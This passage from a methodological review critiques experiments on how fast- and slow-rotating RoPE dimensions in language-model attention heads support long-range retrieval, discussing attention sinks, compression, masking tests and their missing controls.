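| Rotate-half | Both coordinates of pairs 0 to 5, and the first coordinate of pairs 6 to 63 | The second coordinate of pairs 6 to 63 |

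In interleaved order, the test compares the 35 fastest-rotating pairs with the 29 slowest, as the conclusion requires. But 58 of the 64 pairs have one coordinate in each set in rotate-half order, so the test would mostly compare two halves of the same pairs, and its result would have little to do with rotation speed.

Liu and colleagues do not link to their code, which does not seem to be public, so the order remains unknown. The Hugging Face library uses the rotate-half order, which suggests that they did too, and selecting dimensions 0 to 69 there would give the mixed sets. However, the critical-dimension formula counts dimensions from fast to slow, and *LongLLaDA*, which has the same first author, writes each pair as two neighbouring dimensions. Papers can use this notation even when their software does not. For example, Chiang and Yogatama note that they assume a fast-to-slow order although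 programs rearrange the dimensions in practice.

The size of the gap is the best clue. Nothing in RoPE favours the second coordinate of a pair over the first. Turning both a query's arrow and a key's arrow by 90 degrees swaps the two coordinates, apart from a change of sign, and leaves the score unchanged. Training could still produce a preference in a particular head, but we have little reason to expect the same preference in most heads.

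Measurements in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) fit this expectation. For each of the 32 heads in one layer of Llama-2-7B, the paper lists the dimension that contributes most to the attention sink's score. That dimension is in the lower half in 17 heads and in the upper half in 15. If the noise test had used the mixed sets, we would therefore expect similar damage from both, and a gap of 44 points would be hard to explain. Liu and colleagues probably did compare fast pairs with slow ones, but confirming this would require their code.

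### Attention sinks as a rival explanation

Even if the upper dimensions were the slow pairs, noise on them could have lowered the needle score by disrupting the attention sinks rather than by destroying information from far back in the text.

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. In that case, many heads put most of their weight on a sink whose value vector is close to zero, so they add almost nothing to the model's calculation. If noise lowers the sink's score or raises the scores of other tokens, weight moves to tokens with larger value vectors, and the head adds irrelevant information.

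Losing attention sinks can severely damage a model's predictions. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes an experiment by Xiao and colleagues in which a model kept only the most recent tokens in its cache. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude when the first few tokens of the text dropped out, and keeping just four of them restored it. Those tokens carry almost no meaning, so their content can't explain the recovery.

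*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes a more targeted intervention in a model that processes audio and video as well as text. Disabling the dimensions used to identify sinks reduced all four reported scores to zero, even when they were disabled only in the sink token. Disabling them in tokens that a different criterion labelled as sinks left performance largely unchanged.

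*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) connects the loss of sinks to rotation. According to the paper, queries and keys form two clusters on opposite sides of the origin, so an ordinary query and key have a negative dot product. The sink's key lies near the origin, so its dot product is close to zero, which is higher than the others. In texts longer than those used in training, further rotation makes the clusters overlap, so some dot products become positive and the sink loses its weight. Noise could produce a similar failure by pushing the scores of ordinary tokens above the sink's.

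Noise on the upper dimensions would have this effect only if sinks depended on slow pairs, as Chen and colleagues found they do in Llama-2-7B. The two dimensions that contribute most to the sink's score there supply about 75 per cent of its positive part, and they are typically near pair 55 of 64. At base 10,000, such a pair takes about 17,000 tokens to make a full turn, so it can favour the first token from almost anywhere in the text. In about 80 per cent of cases, the two dimensions belong to the same pair. Sinks would then explain the gap only if the model used interleaved storage, which would put both dimensions in Liu and colleagues' upper set, where the noise was most harmful. Rotate-half storage would put one in each set.

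Xiong, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *DoPE*, offer a mathematical reason for the link. Because a slow pair turns little, all its keys can point in roughly the same direction after rotation. Their contributions then reinforce one another instead of cancelling, and the strongest pattern in that pair's scores grows in proportion to the number of tokens. This explains how a slow pair can have a large, steady influence on attention, but not why the first token should benefit.

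Evidence also suggests that models can tolerate some disruption of this kind. Xiong and colleagues randomised the queries or keys of one to five selected heads and ran a needle test at about 24,000 tokens. Seven of 11 configurations scored above the baseline of 91.9, although the worst scored 76.2. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that many sink heads contribute little to a model's tasks, even though removing the first token can severely harm a model that relies on it. Disturbing a few heads is therefore much milder than disturbing all of them, as Liu and colleagues appear to have done. Even in their test, the sinks probably didn't fail completely, since the model still scored 53.20.

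The two explanations predict different results on a short-range task. If the upper dimensions hold long-range information, adding noise to them should only slightly reduce performance on a task that depends on nearby words. If the noise disrupts attention sinks, performance on that task should drop substantially too. Without results on such a task, both halves of the conclusion remain uncertain.

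A more direct test would keep each head's weight on the sink at its original level and let the noise change only how the head divides the remaining weight. If the needle score recovered, the loss of sinks would be the main cause of the drop. The sink's contribution can be held fixed because it hardly varies from text to text. When Chen and colleagues replaced the keys and values of sink tokens in Llama-2-7B with precomputed averages, average accuracy on eight reasoning tasks stayed at 62.44 per cent, and perplexity rose only from 5.47 to 5.48.

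### What compression adds

To choose which dimensions to compress, Liu and colleagues compressed and reconstructed every dimension, then gave priority to those with the smallest mean squared error. They didn't use the noise test for this choice.

The compression treats a dimension's values across successive tokens as a curve and approximates it with a fixed set of waves. With 512 frequencies, it stores 1,024 numbers per dimension, however long the text is. For a window of 32,000 tokens, the shortest wave spans about 63 tokens, so the reconstruction loses most changes from one token to the next.

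From layer 2 onward, the dimensions with the smallest errors were more often lower ones. This is only weak evidence that long-range retrieval doesn't need lower dimensions in full detail, because a dimension whose values are all close to zero will have a small squared error even if the compression destroys its pattern. The selection could therefore partly reflect the size of the values instead of their role.

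The method also compresses far more dimensions than the lower set contains. Outside the first four and last eight layers, it compresses 80 per cent of the key dimensions, or about 102 of 128 per head, which must include at least 32 of the 58 upper dimensions on average. In the first four layers, it compresses 90 per cent, including at least 45 upper dimensions. If the compressed models can still retrieve distant facts, most of the upper dimensions in these layers don't have to be kept at full precision.

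In needle tests with 32,000 tokens, FourierAttention came closer to the original models' performance than the four other compression methods did. Results on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, were more mixed. Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 39.49 to 36.98, and its passage-retrieval score fell from 26.75 to 16.07. Llama-3.2-3B's passage-retrieval score rose slightly, from 7.00 to 8.32. The larger model's drop in passage retrieval suggests that some of the compressed detail matters for long-range retrieval.

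Compression disturbs the model less than the noise test does, in two ways. The model processes the prompt with its original keys and values, and uses the compressed ones only while generating the answer. The method also preserves every dimension of the first four tokens and the most recent 1,024. This protects the attention sinks, but it means the compression results can't show whether attention to nearby tokens depends on the lower dimensions.

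Liu and colleagues don't report a test that compresses the upper dimensions and keeps the lower ones. They did reverse the priority between keys and values, and between lower and upper layers. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 97.25 and 94.00 under those two schemes on harder needle tests with 4,000 tokens. Reversing the choice of dimensions would be informative here because the attention sinks are protected. If retrieval then failed while the first four tokens remained intact, damage to the sinks' own keys could not be the cause, and the case that the upper dimensions carry long-range information would be much stronger.

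## Masking fast and slow dimensions in retrieval heads

Chiang and Yogatama zeroed fast or slow dimensions in selected heads and varied the answer's position in a prompt of fixed length. This let them compare nearby text with distant text, which Liu and colleagues had no task for. They also ran a short arithmetic task, and its results make the long-range interpretation harder to defend.

### Why fast pairs might go unused

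The hypothesis concerns heads that must find something at an unpredictable distance. Take a query and a key that ought to match, with arrows of length 1 in some pair. The pair adds cos(θ_p Δ + φ) to the dot product, where φ is the angle between the arrows before rotation. If the key is equally likely to lie at any distance from 0 to N − 1, the pair's average contribution is at most

|sin(Nθ_p / 2)| / (N |sin(θ_p / 2)|).

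For N = 2,048 and base 500,000, this limit is below 0.001 for the fastest pair, 0.69 for pair 32 and almost 1 for the slowest. The fastest pair acts much like noise, raising or lowering the dot product by as much as 1 depending on the key's position. Training should therefore shrink the arrows in fast pairs, leaving long-range heads with dimensions they hardly use. Chiang and Yogatama call this dimension inefficiency.

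The argument holds only if the distance is unpredictable as well as long. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaRoPE*, trained a small one-head transformer to report whether a marked token lay inside a 32-token window centred on 512. When the head had eight dimensions, it relied mainly on the second-fastest of its four pairs. At base 10,000 that pair turns once in about 63 tokens, so the window covers half a turn. With wider windows, the head relied more on slower pairs. A fairly fast pair can therefore help find a distant token whose approximate position is known in advance, but a question about a pile of documents doesn't indicate where the relevant token is.

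### A toy retrieval task

Chiang and Yogatama first tried the idea on a single attention head, without any language. The head learned 1,000 triples, each consisting of a query, a key and a value. In each trial it received the keys and values of 128 randomly drawn triples, at positions up to 2,048, and had to return the value that belonged to a given query. With a for the head's output, the probability of the right value was

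P(v_i | q_i) = exp(a · v_i) / Σ_j exp(a · v_j),

and training adjusted the queries, keys and values to make this probability high. One version of the head rotated the keys and the other did not.

With rotation, the learned queries and keys had smaller values in the fastest dimensions. Removing those dimensions barely changed the loss, while removing the slowest ones raised it a lot. Neither pattern appeared without rotation, which is good evidence that rotation caused both.

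However, the task favours the hypothesis. The right value is the same wherever its key is, so tracking position does not help the head. A version with all keys within a few tokens of the query would have shown whether the head uses the fast dimensions at short distances.

### Signs of use in trained models

Chiang and Yogatama then studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which all have 128 dimensions per head. A model computes each query dimension as a weighted sum of the numbers that represent a token. The sum of the absolute values of the weights, called the L1 norm, roughly indicates how large the dimension can become. On average, this norm rises from the fast dimensions to the slow ones in all three models.

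This proxy is easy to compute, but it ignores the keys that the queries multiply. Averaging over heads can also hide large differences between them. In Llama-3-8B, Wang and colleagues found one head that used its pairs fairly evenly and another that relied on only a few.

A second measure uses each head's output. For every head, Chiang and Yogatama trained a mask u of 128 numbers between 0 and 1, which multiply the query's dimensions, to minimise

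‖Attn(q, K, V) − Attn(q ⊙ u, K, V)‖² + (1/128) ‖u‖₁.

The first term penalises any change in the head's output, and the second penalises every dimension the mask keeps. Keeping one dimension in full adds 1/128, or about 0.008, to the loss, so dropping a dimension lowers the loss if the squared error grows by less than that. The trained value of u is the dimension's utility score. Because the penalty for keeping a dimension is the same for every head, a head with small outputs can get low scores even for dimensions that are important to its output.

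Average utility scores also rose from the fast dimensions to the slow ones. As a check, Chiang and Yogatama zeroed all dimensions that scored below 0.5 and had the models answer questions about documents again. Average accuracy went from 54.1 to 54.2 per cent in Llama, from 56.7 to 57.6 in OLMo and from 58.7 to 57.4 in Qwen. Removing those dimensions evidently did little harm on this task. But the masks were trained on the same questions, and the paper doesn't report how many dimensions scored below 0.5, so it is hard to judge how demanding the check was.

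To see whether long-range heads differ from the rest, they scored each head by how strongly the question and answer tokens attend to the instructions and documents, leaving out the first token because it is often an attention sink. Higher-scoring heads tended to have higher utility in their 16 slowest dimensions, with correlations of 0.38 in Llama, 0.20 in OLMo and 0.54 in Qwen. For the 16 fastest, the correlations were −0.34, −0.12 and 0.10, so Qwen's result went slightly against the hypothesis. Even Llama's −0.34 accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation between heads.

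A high utility score also doesn't mean that a dimension helps the model answer correctly, because the dimension could change the head's output for the worse. Chiang and Yogatama acknowledge this problem and test accuracy directly for this reason.

### Moving the answer

For the direct test, they selected heads with an attention score above 0.5, which they call retrieval heads, and zeroed the 16 or 32 fastest or slowest dimensions in all of them. They tested the models on the 2,655 questions of the 20-document task from *Lost in the Middle*. An output counts as correct if it includes any accepted answer.

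| Model | Dimensions zeroed | Answer in 1st document | Answer in 10th | Answer in 20th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 60.5 | 53.2 | 48.6 | 54.1 |
| Llama | 32 fastest | 59.5 | 52.8 | 47.9 | 53.4 |
| Llama | 16 slowest | 13.8 | 17.3 | 52.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama | 32 slowest | 4.1 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 15.2 |
| OLMo | None | 59.3 | 53.5 | 57.2 | 56.7 |
| OLMo | 32 fastest | 60.8 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
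| OLMo | 16 slowest | 42.2 | 40.1 | 56.1 | 46.2 |
| OLMo | 32 slowest | 29.9 | 33.4 | 46.5 | 36.6 |
| Qwen | None | 60.4 | 57.1 | 58.6 | 58.7 |
| Qwen | 32 fastest | 60.7 | 51.2 | 57.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen | 16 slowest | 19.6 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.9 |
| Qwen | 32 slowest | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Llama's average accuracy fell by 0.7 points without its 32 fastest dimensions and by 39 points without its 32 slowest. Zeroing only the 16 fastest raised the average in all three models, by 0.2 to 2.6 points, but the standard error of a single accuracy is about one point, so the smaller gains may be chance. The fast dimensions do matter in some cases, since Qwen lost 6 points on answers in the tenth document without its 32 fastest.

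The order in which dimensions are stored matters less here than in the noise test on Llama. Even if the masks followed the rotate-half order, the first 32 dimensions would belong to the 32 fastest pairs and the last 32 to the 32 slowest, so the test would still compare fast pairs with slow ones.

Moving the answer is a useful internal control because the prompt keeps the same question and 20 documents. Its length doesn't change, so the greater fragility of long texts can't explain a difference in accuracy between positions. If a mask stopped the model from understanding questions or writing answers, accuracy should fall at all three positions.

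In Llama, zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions lowered accuracy by 47 points for the first document and 36 for the tenth, but raised it by 3 for the last. The intact model does worst on the last document, so the mask reversed the order. OLMo showed a milder version of this pattern, losing 17, 13 and 1 points. Qwen lost 41, 37 and 39 points, which left its accuracy at about 20 per cent. That is high enough for a difference between positions to show, so the mask probably damaged something Qwen needs at any distance. With the 32 slowest dimensions zeroed, Qwen gets almost nothing right, so no such difference could show. Zeroing only four or eight dimensions might have revealed one.

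A model can answer some of these questions from memory, so a failure to retrieve should not by itself bring its score down to zero. In *Lost in the Middle*, the tested models got between 31.5 and 56.1 per cent right without any documents. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024) gives 27.2 per cent for Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is closely related to the Llama model here, on questions from the same source. The masked Llama scored well below that, at 13.8 per cent. It may have copied wrong answers from the distractors, which are passages that a search system picked as relevant to the question. Qwen's 0.6 per cent looks more like a breakdown of the whole model.

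The slow dimensions are nearly insensitive to distance in these prompts, despite the gradient in Llama and OLMo. The prompts are about 3,000 tokens long, so the first document is nearly that far from the question and the last is within about 150 tokens. At base 500,000, the 16 slowest dimensions belong to pairs that need more than 600,000 tokens for a full turn. Their rotation differs by less than two degrees between the two distances, so they contribute almost equally to a match in either document. This is consistent with Barbero and colleagues' suspicion that such pairs carry meaning more than position.

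The effect of distance must therefore come from how well the model compensates for losing these dimensions. The faster pairs in the same heads may be reliable enough over 150 tokens to find the answer. Alternatively, heads that attend to nearby text, which were not masked, may retrieve it from the last document. Removing the selected heads entirely would help distinguish these explanations. If Llama still answered about half the questions when the answer was in the last document, other heads would be finding it.

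### A task without long context

In their February 2025 preprint, Chiang and Yogatama concluded that the slow dimensions are crucial for long-distance attention and less so at shorter distances. After reviewers suggested a task without long context, Chiang and Yogatama added GSM8K, a set of school math problems, each a few sentences long, to the version published in July 2025. They applied the same kinds of masks to the retrieval heads for this task. They also added a larger model, OLMo-2-32B.

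| Model | No mask | 32 fastest zeroed | 16 slowest zeroed | 32 slowest zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 59.7 | 59.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| OLMo 7B | 64.6 | 61.6 | 29.3 | 18.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 81.8 | 72.5 | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| OLMo 32B | 83.3 | 84.4 | 74.8 | 21.8 |

The published paper therefore describes the slow dimensions as crucial even for a task without long context. The Llama results are strange because zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions leaves the model able to use the last document but almost unable to solve a short math problem, although both tasks involve nearby text.

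The number of steps may explain the difference. Answering a question from a document can take a single successful look-up, whereas a worked solution requires the model to return repeatedly to the problem and its own earlier results. If a solution needed ten look-ups and each succeeded 63 per cent of the time, all ten would succeed in only 1 per cent of cases. Wu and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. Masking retrieval heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct seriously harmed its performance on GSM8K when it wrote out its reasoning, and in typical errors it missed important information in the problem. GSM8K therefore requires retrieval, though only over short distances, and the collapse need not mean that the mask damaged the model's general abilities.

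Results for the larger OLMo show how much the comparison depends on dose. Chiang and Yogatama tested this model on the 20-document task only with the answer in the first document. It scored 78.0 there without a mask.

| Slowest dimensions zeroed | Points lost, answer in 1st document | Points lost, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21.6 | 8.6 |
| 32 | 28.0 | 61.6 |
| 64 | 35.0 | 81.9 |

The long-range task seems to need the slow dimensions more than the short task does when 16 dimensions are zeroed, but the order reverses at 32. This may be partly because the model can answer some document questions from memory, while the mathematics problems are new to it. A researcher who tested only one of these doses could have drawn either conclusion, depending on the dose. Zeroing the 64 fastest dimensions, half of those in each selected head, raised accuracy on the first document to 80.3 and lowered GSM8K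 accuracy by only 1.5 points.

On the four other long-context tasks in the published version, masking slow dimensions again caused most of the drop in scores. Llama found a hidden passkey every time with its 32 fastest dimensions masked, but never with its 16 slowest masked. On a task that asks which passage matches a summary, masking the 16 slowest lowered its score from 94.7 to 4.8. OLMo 7B scored only 20 and 3 on these two tasks before any masking, so its results there are not very informative.

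One result hints at the reverse pattern. Zeroing the 32 fastest dimensions lowered Qwen's score by 9 points on GSM8K but only 2 on the document questions. This falls short of a double dissociation because zeroing the slow dimensions ruins performance on both tasks. The choice of heads also makes harm from a fast mask hard to detect. Fast pairs matter most in heads that attend to the previous token, but these heads pay little attention to the documents, so most of them weren't masked. The results therefore can't show that the rest of the model could do without its fast dimensions.

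### Missing controls

Chiang and Yogatama did not zero random dimensions as a control. The fast mask partly serves as one, because it removes the same number of dimensions from the same heads and does little harm, so the number of missing dimensions can't fully explain the damage from the slow mask. But the slow dimensions have larger L1 norms, so the slow mask probably removes a larger part of each score. Zeroing random sets of dimensions that affect the scores as much as the slow mask does would have controlled for this difference.

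They also did not apply the slow mask to other heads, which is a serious gap given their definition of a retrieval head. Wu and colleagues required a head to attend to the exact token that the model was copying. Here a head qualifies if more than half of its attention goes to the instructions and documents, which make up nearly the whole prompt, so a head that spread its attention evenly over every token would easily pass. The mask may therefore have affected heads that gather general information for many kinds of task, which is another possible reason for the collapse on GSM8K.

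The paper doesn't report how many heads passed in each model either, so Qwen's heavier losses could mean that it depends more on slow dimensions, or just that the mask covered more of its heads. Zeroing the slow dimensions in an equal number of other heads from the same layers would show whether the damage is specific to retrieval heads. Bayram later added this control and another that zeroes random dimensions.

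It would also help to mask the fast dimensions instead, to test whether the slow ones are enough for retrieval. The token-selection method in *Full Attention Strikes Back* depends on this, because it compares only the slow dimensions of retrieval heads. The losses from masking the slow dimensions don't settle the question, since a model can need those dimensions without being able to retrieve from them alone.

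## Repeating the masking test with controls in five models

In June 2026, Bayram repeated the masking test with controls that Chiang and Yogatama had left out. One control zeroes random dimensions in the same heads, and another zeroes the slow dimensions in heads that don't retrieve. In OLMo-2-7B, the results of both controls were consistent with retrieval heads depending on their slow pairs. Results from four other models suggest the same, but they vary widely with how many heads were masked and how those heads were found.

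The task is a needle test with a five-character passphrase. An answer is correct only if the whole passphrase is right, and recall is the share of correct answers.

### Finding the heads

Bayram kept the threshold of 0.1 but replaced Wu and colleagues' retrieval score with a quicker one, which checks in a single pass where each head's highest attention weight falls. Depending on the random seed, this method selected 81 to 87 heads in OLMo-2-7B, 58 to 63 in Qwen2.5-7B, 47 to 50 in Llama-3.1-8B and 33 to 42 in Llama-2-7B.

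To check that these heads matter, Bayram zeroed their entire output at text lengths of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. Removing 87 heads from OLMo lowered average recall from 1.00 to 0, while removing 87 other heads chosen at random had no effect. In Qwen, removing 58 retrieval heads lowered recall to 0.58, and removing random heads again had no effect. Bayram calls this a double dissociation, but that term is too strong for a comparison on one task.

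The control also helps rule out a programming error that *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* found in existing code. That code zeroed a head's share of the output after the layer had mixed the outputs of all its heads. In GPT-2 small, the effects measured this way had almost no correlation with the heads' real effects (0.06), and none of the five heads that looked most important were among the correct five. With such an error, masking Bayram's retrieval heads would probably have done about as much damage as masking random heads.

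### Why masking one head showed nothing

Bayram first zeroed 16 dimensions in each of the 30 OLMo heads with the highest retrieval scores, one head at a time. Recall stayed at 1.00 for every head and every set of dimensions tested.

This is a ceiling effect. The intact model gets every passphrase right, presumably with some margin, and recall can't fall until the damage makes a wrong character more likely than the right one. Other retrieval heads can also compensate for one damaged head. The result therefore doesn't show that the dimensions are unused.

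The probability a model gives to the right answer is a more sensitive measure than recall, because it can fall while the answer stays correct. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, GPT-2 small solved 99.5 per cent of a set of copying problems. Zeroing one of its five most important heads lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. Zeroing a random head lowered the log probability by 0.03 on average. Bayram kept recall as the measure and instead strengthened the perturbation by masking all 30 heads at once.

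### Masking thirty heads

Bayram selected dimensions by rotation frequency. In OLMo's rotate-half order, the 16 slowest dimensions are at positions 56 to 63 and 120 to 127. The last 16 positions instead hold one coordinate from each of the 16 slowest pairs. Bayram lists selection by frequency as an addition to the original test, although Chiang and Yogatama also defined their sets by speed.

The test used 200 texts of 4,096 tokens, with the passphrase in the middle.

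| Dimensions zeroed in each of 30 heads | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| 16 slowest | 0.885 |
| 16 fastest | 1.00 |
| 16 random | 1.00 |
| 16 with the largest query weights | 1.00 |
| 16 with the smallest query weights | 0.985 |
| 16 slowest, in non-retrieval heads from the same layers | 1.00 |

A loss of 11.5 points is small but very unlikely to be chance. The slow and fast masks were tested on the same 200 texts. On 23 of them, the model failed with the slow mask and succeeded with the fast one, and the reverse never happened. If the two masks were equally harmful, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of all 23 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)²³, or 2.4 in 10 million. Two further seeds gave recall of 0.860 and 0.910. A new seed changes the test texts but not the trained model, so these results can't show whether another OLMo, trained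 from scratch, would behave the same way.

The rows on query weights show that zeroing the 16 dimensions with the largest weights left recall at 1.00. This control matters because slow dimensions tend to have larger query weights, so masking them might do more harm just because it removes more. Bayram concludes that a dimension's frequency matters, not the size of its weights.

However, weight size is a rough guide to what a dimension adds to the score, especially in OLMo. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on these models, OLMo 2 normalises queries and keys after computing them from the weights. This step, RMSNorm, normally includes a learned factor for each dimension, so a dimension with large weights can still end up with small values. Neither set of dimensions was matched to the slow set by contribution to the attention scores. Zeroing acts on the difference between the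 needle and the other tokens, and the slow mask may still have removed a larger difference.

### More dimensions

Bayram then varied the number of dimensions zeroed in the same 30 OLMo heads, using one seed.

| Dimensions zeroed per head | Recall, random | Recall, slowest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.985 | 0.015 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.885 | 0.115 |
| 32 | 0.98 | 0.175 | 0.805 |
| 48 | 0.87 | 0.115 | 0.755 |
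| 64 | 0.375 | 0.070 | 0.305 |

Masking 32 random dimensions lowered the model's recall by two points, while masking 32 slow dimensions lowered it by 82.5. This difference is hard to explain unless the slow dimensions have a special role.

The gap narrows beyond 32 masked dimensions, although the paper describes it as widening as more are masked. Masking 64 random dimensions also makes most answers wrong, with recall falling to 0.375. An average random set of 64 contains 16 of the 32 slowest dimensions, but masking only the 16 slowest left recall at 0.885, so something else must have contributed to the fall. The faster dimensions may matter when enough of them are masked.

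Broken pairs could also be responsible. If the random sets consist of single dimensions, a set of 64 takes both coordinates from about 16 pairs and one coordinate from about 32. Suppose the zeroing comes after rotation, and A and B are the angles of the query's and key's arrows in one pair. With one coordinate gone, the pair contributes cos A cos B times the arrows' lengths, and

cos A cos B = ½ cos(A − B) + ½ cos(A + B).

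The first term is half the normal contribution. The second term depends on the positions of the two tokens in the text, so it adds an error that an intact pair would never produce. Drawing whole pairs at random would remove this problem.

The fall is also steep partly because of the scoring, which gives credit only when all five characters are right. If the model got each character right independently, recall of 0.885 would correspond to 98 per cent of characters correct, and recall of 0.175 to 71 per cent. Errors are probably not independent, but all-or-nothing scoring still turns a moderate loss in accuracy per character into a much larger loss in recall.

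### How specific is the damage?

Zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions in an equal number of non-retrieval heads left OLMo's recall at 1.00 with all three seeds. These heads came from the same layers as the retrieval heads, so depth can't explain the difference. The lack of this control was the most serious gap in the original test.

The evidence that the mask spares other abilities is weaker. The mask raised perplexity on eight plain passages of 4,096 tokens from 2.17 to 2.19, or 0.9 per cent. Bayram divides this rise by the 11.5 per cent fall in recall to get a ratio of 0.08, and counts the effect as specific to retrieval if the ratio is below 0.33. Bayram fixed the cutoff in advance, but the two percentages aren't on a common scale. Recall can fall by at most 100 per cent and depends entirely on finding the needle, while perplexity averages over thousands of tokens, most of which the model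 can predict without retrieving anything.

That average can hide a serious failure on a few tokens. A rise of 0.9 per cent could mean that every token became very slightly harder to predict, or that 99 per cent of tokens were unaffected and the model's probability for the other 1 per cent fell by more than half. The baseline perplexity of 2.17 is low for ordinary prose, which suggests that the passages were highly predictable and so a mild test. In the instruction-tuned OLMo, Chiang and Yogatama found that masking the same number of slow dimensions more than halved accuracy on short mathematics problems. They masked a different set of heads, so the two results don't conflict, but a small rise in perplexity doesn't rule out a loss like that.

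Tasks scored by accuracy make better controls than perplexity. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, disabled retrieval heads by replacing their queries with an average query. They asked the models which country a city belongs to, who well-known people are, and the answers to simple sums. Accuracy on these questions did not change, while retrieval collapsed. Running the same questions under the slow mask would show more about its side effects.

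In Qwen2.5-7B, masking the 16 slowest dimensions of 30 heads lowered recall to 0.31 on average over three seeds, far below OLMo's 0.885. The damage was also less specific, since perplexity rose by about 10 per cent and masking non-retrieval heads lowered recall to 0.92. Bayram therefore describes the slow dimensions in Qwen as mainly, but not only, serving retrieval.

In Qwen, removing 58 retrieval heads entirely left recall at 0.58, yet removing an eighth of the dimensions from 30 of them left it at 0.31. The comparison isn't exact, because the first figure averages over three text lengths and the second comes from the longest of them. But damaging a head could well reduce recall more than removing it, because a removed head adds nothing to the model's calculation, whereas a head with damaged scores may attend to the wrong tokens and pass on their content. Li and Janson called this kind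 of misleading signal spoofing. If it occurs here, the drop still shows that the heads depend on their slow dimensions, but it overstates how much information those dimensions carry. Removing the same 30 heads entirely, at the same text length, would show how large the overstatement is.

### One needle position

In these masking tests, the passphrase was always halfway through the text, about 2,000 tokens from the question. Bayram interprets the result as evidence that slow dimensions encode long-range position, although pairs this slow barely rotate over 4,096 tokens. Because the passphrase was never close to the question, we can't tell whether the mask impairs only long-range retrieval or retrieval at any distance. Chiang and Yogatama varied the answer's position, and in their Qwen model the slow mask was about equally harmful at all three positions.

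The only evidence on distance is one run of Qwen at 8,192 tokens, with the same heads masked. Recall was 0.217, against 0.28 at 4,096 tokens with the same seed, and the paper concludes that dependence on slow dimensions grows with context. The reported figures imply 120 texts at the longer length, so the standard error of the difference is about five points, and a gap of six points could easily be chance. Recall at 4,096 tokens ranged from 0.28 to 0.34 across seeds. Even a real difference would not establish that dependence grows, because the same disturbance to the scores does more harm when there are more distractors.

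Bayram also describes 4,096 tokens as far below the 128,000 that these models support. But OLMo 2 has a context length of only 4,096, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, so the main test used all of it. The same length was well within the limit for most of the other models.

### When too few heads are masked

In Mistral-7B, the effect of masking the slow dimensions depended on how many heads the mask covered. Masking them in 30 heads changed recall by half a point, which at first made them seem unnecessary. But Bayram had found 97 retrieval heads in the model, so that mask covered less than a third of them.

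| Model | Retrieval heads masked | Share of those found | Recall with slow mask minus recall with fast mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30 | 30% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51 | 50% | −0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 101 | 100% | −0.975 |
| Mistral-7B | 30 | 31% | −0.005 |
| Mistral-7B | 60 | 62% | −0.225 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 100% | −0.69 |

The early Mistral result was a false null. A researcher who had stopped at 30 heads would have reported that the effect does not generalise, and any perturbation test carries the same risk if it is stopped too early.

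Retrieval heads can substitute for one another, which helps explain the pattern. When Wu and colleagues masked only the strongest heads, the weaker ones still retrieved parts of the needle, so the model might mention the sandwich but omit the park where one should eat it. Complete failures became common only as they masked more heads.

Later components in a network can also hide damage. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons supplied a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. They weakened the signal from these neurons in steps, then reversed it, and measured how 81 later components responded. Of these, 52 opposed the signal in the intact model and opposed it less as it weakened. Deleting the main neurons therefore also removes some of the opposition to them, so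 the deletion affects the verdict less than it otherwise would.

Ahmad and colleagues studied true-or-false judgements, not retrieval, so their result doesn't prove that Mistral compensated in this way. It does show why a component can play a large role even when disabling it causes only a small loss. They also argue that zeroing is an uncalibrated intervention, because how far it moves a component from its normal value depends on the data. Zeroing 16 dimensions may therefore disrupt one model mildly and another severely, even when it covers the same share of heads in both.

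To make the models more comparable, Bayram masked half of the detected retrieval heads in each of five models. Every model did worse with the slow mask than with the fast one, by 12.5 points in OLMo, 72 in Qwen2.5-7B, 58.5 in Qwen2.5-14B, 19.5 in Gemma-2-9B and 14 in Mistral. Gemma's heads have 256 dimensions, so the mask removed 32 from each. Two of the five figures come from runs already described, and each figure comes from a single seed. Bayram sensibly claims only that the effect has the same direction in every model, not that the sizes can be compared.

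### When the detector misses heads

The paper's worst control failure was in Mistral, where masking the slow dimensions of non-retrieval heads lowered recall to zero. These heads were expected to be irrelevant, but they mattered far more than the retrieval heads.

Bayram suspected that the quick score had missed many of Mistral's real retrieval heads, leaving them among the controls. To test this, the paper redefines the heads with a stricter copy score, closer to the original method, and repeats the experiment on two models. The table shows all the results for masking half of the heads.

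| Model | Comparison | Head score | Slow mask minus fast mask | Recall, slow mask in non-retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Five models | Quick | −0.72 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Two scores | Quick | −0.925 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Two scores | Copy | −1.00 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B | Five models | Quick | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | Two scores | Quick | −0.205 | 0.585 |
| Mistral-7B | Two scores | Copy | −1.00 | 1.00 |

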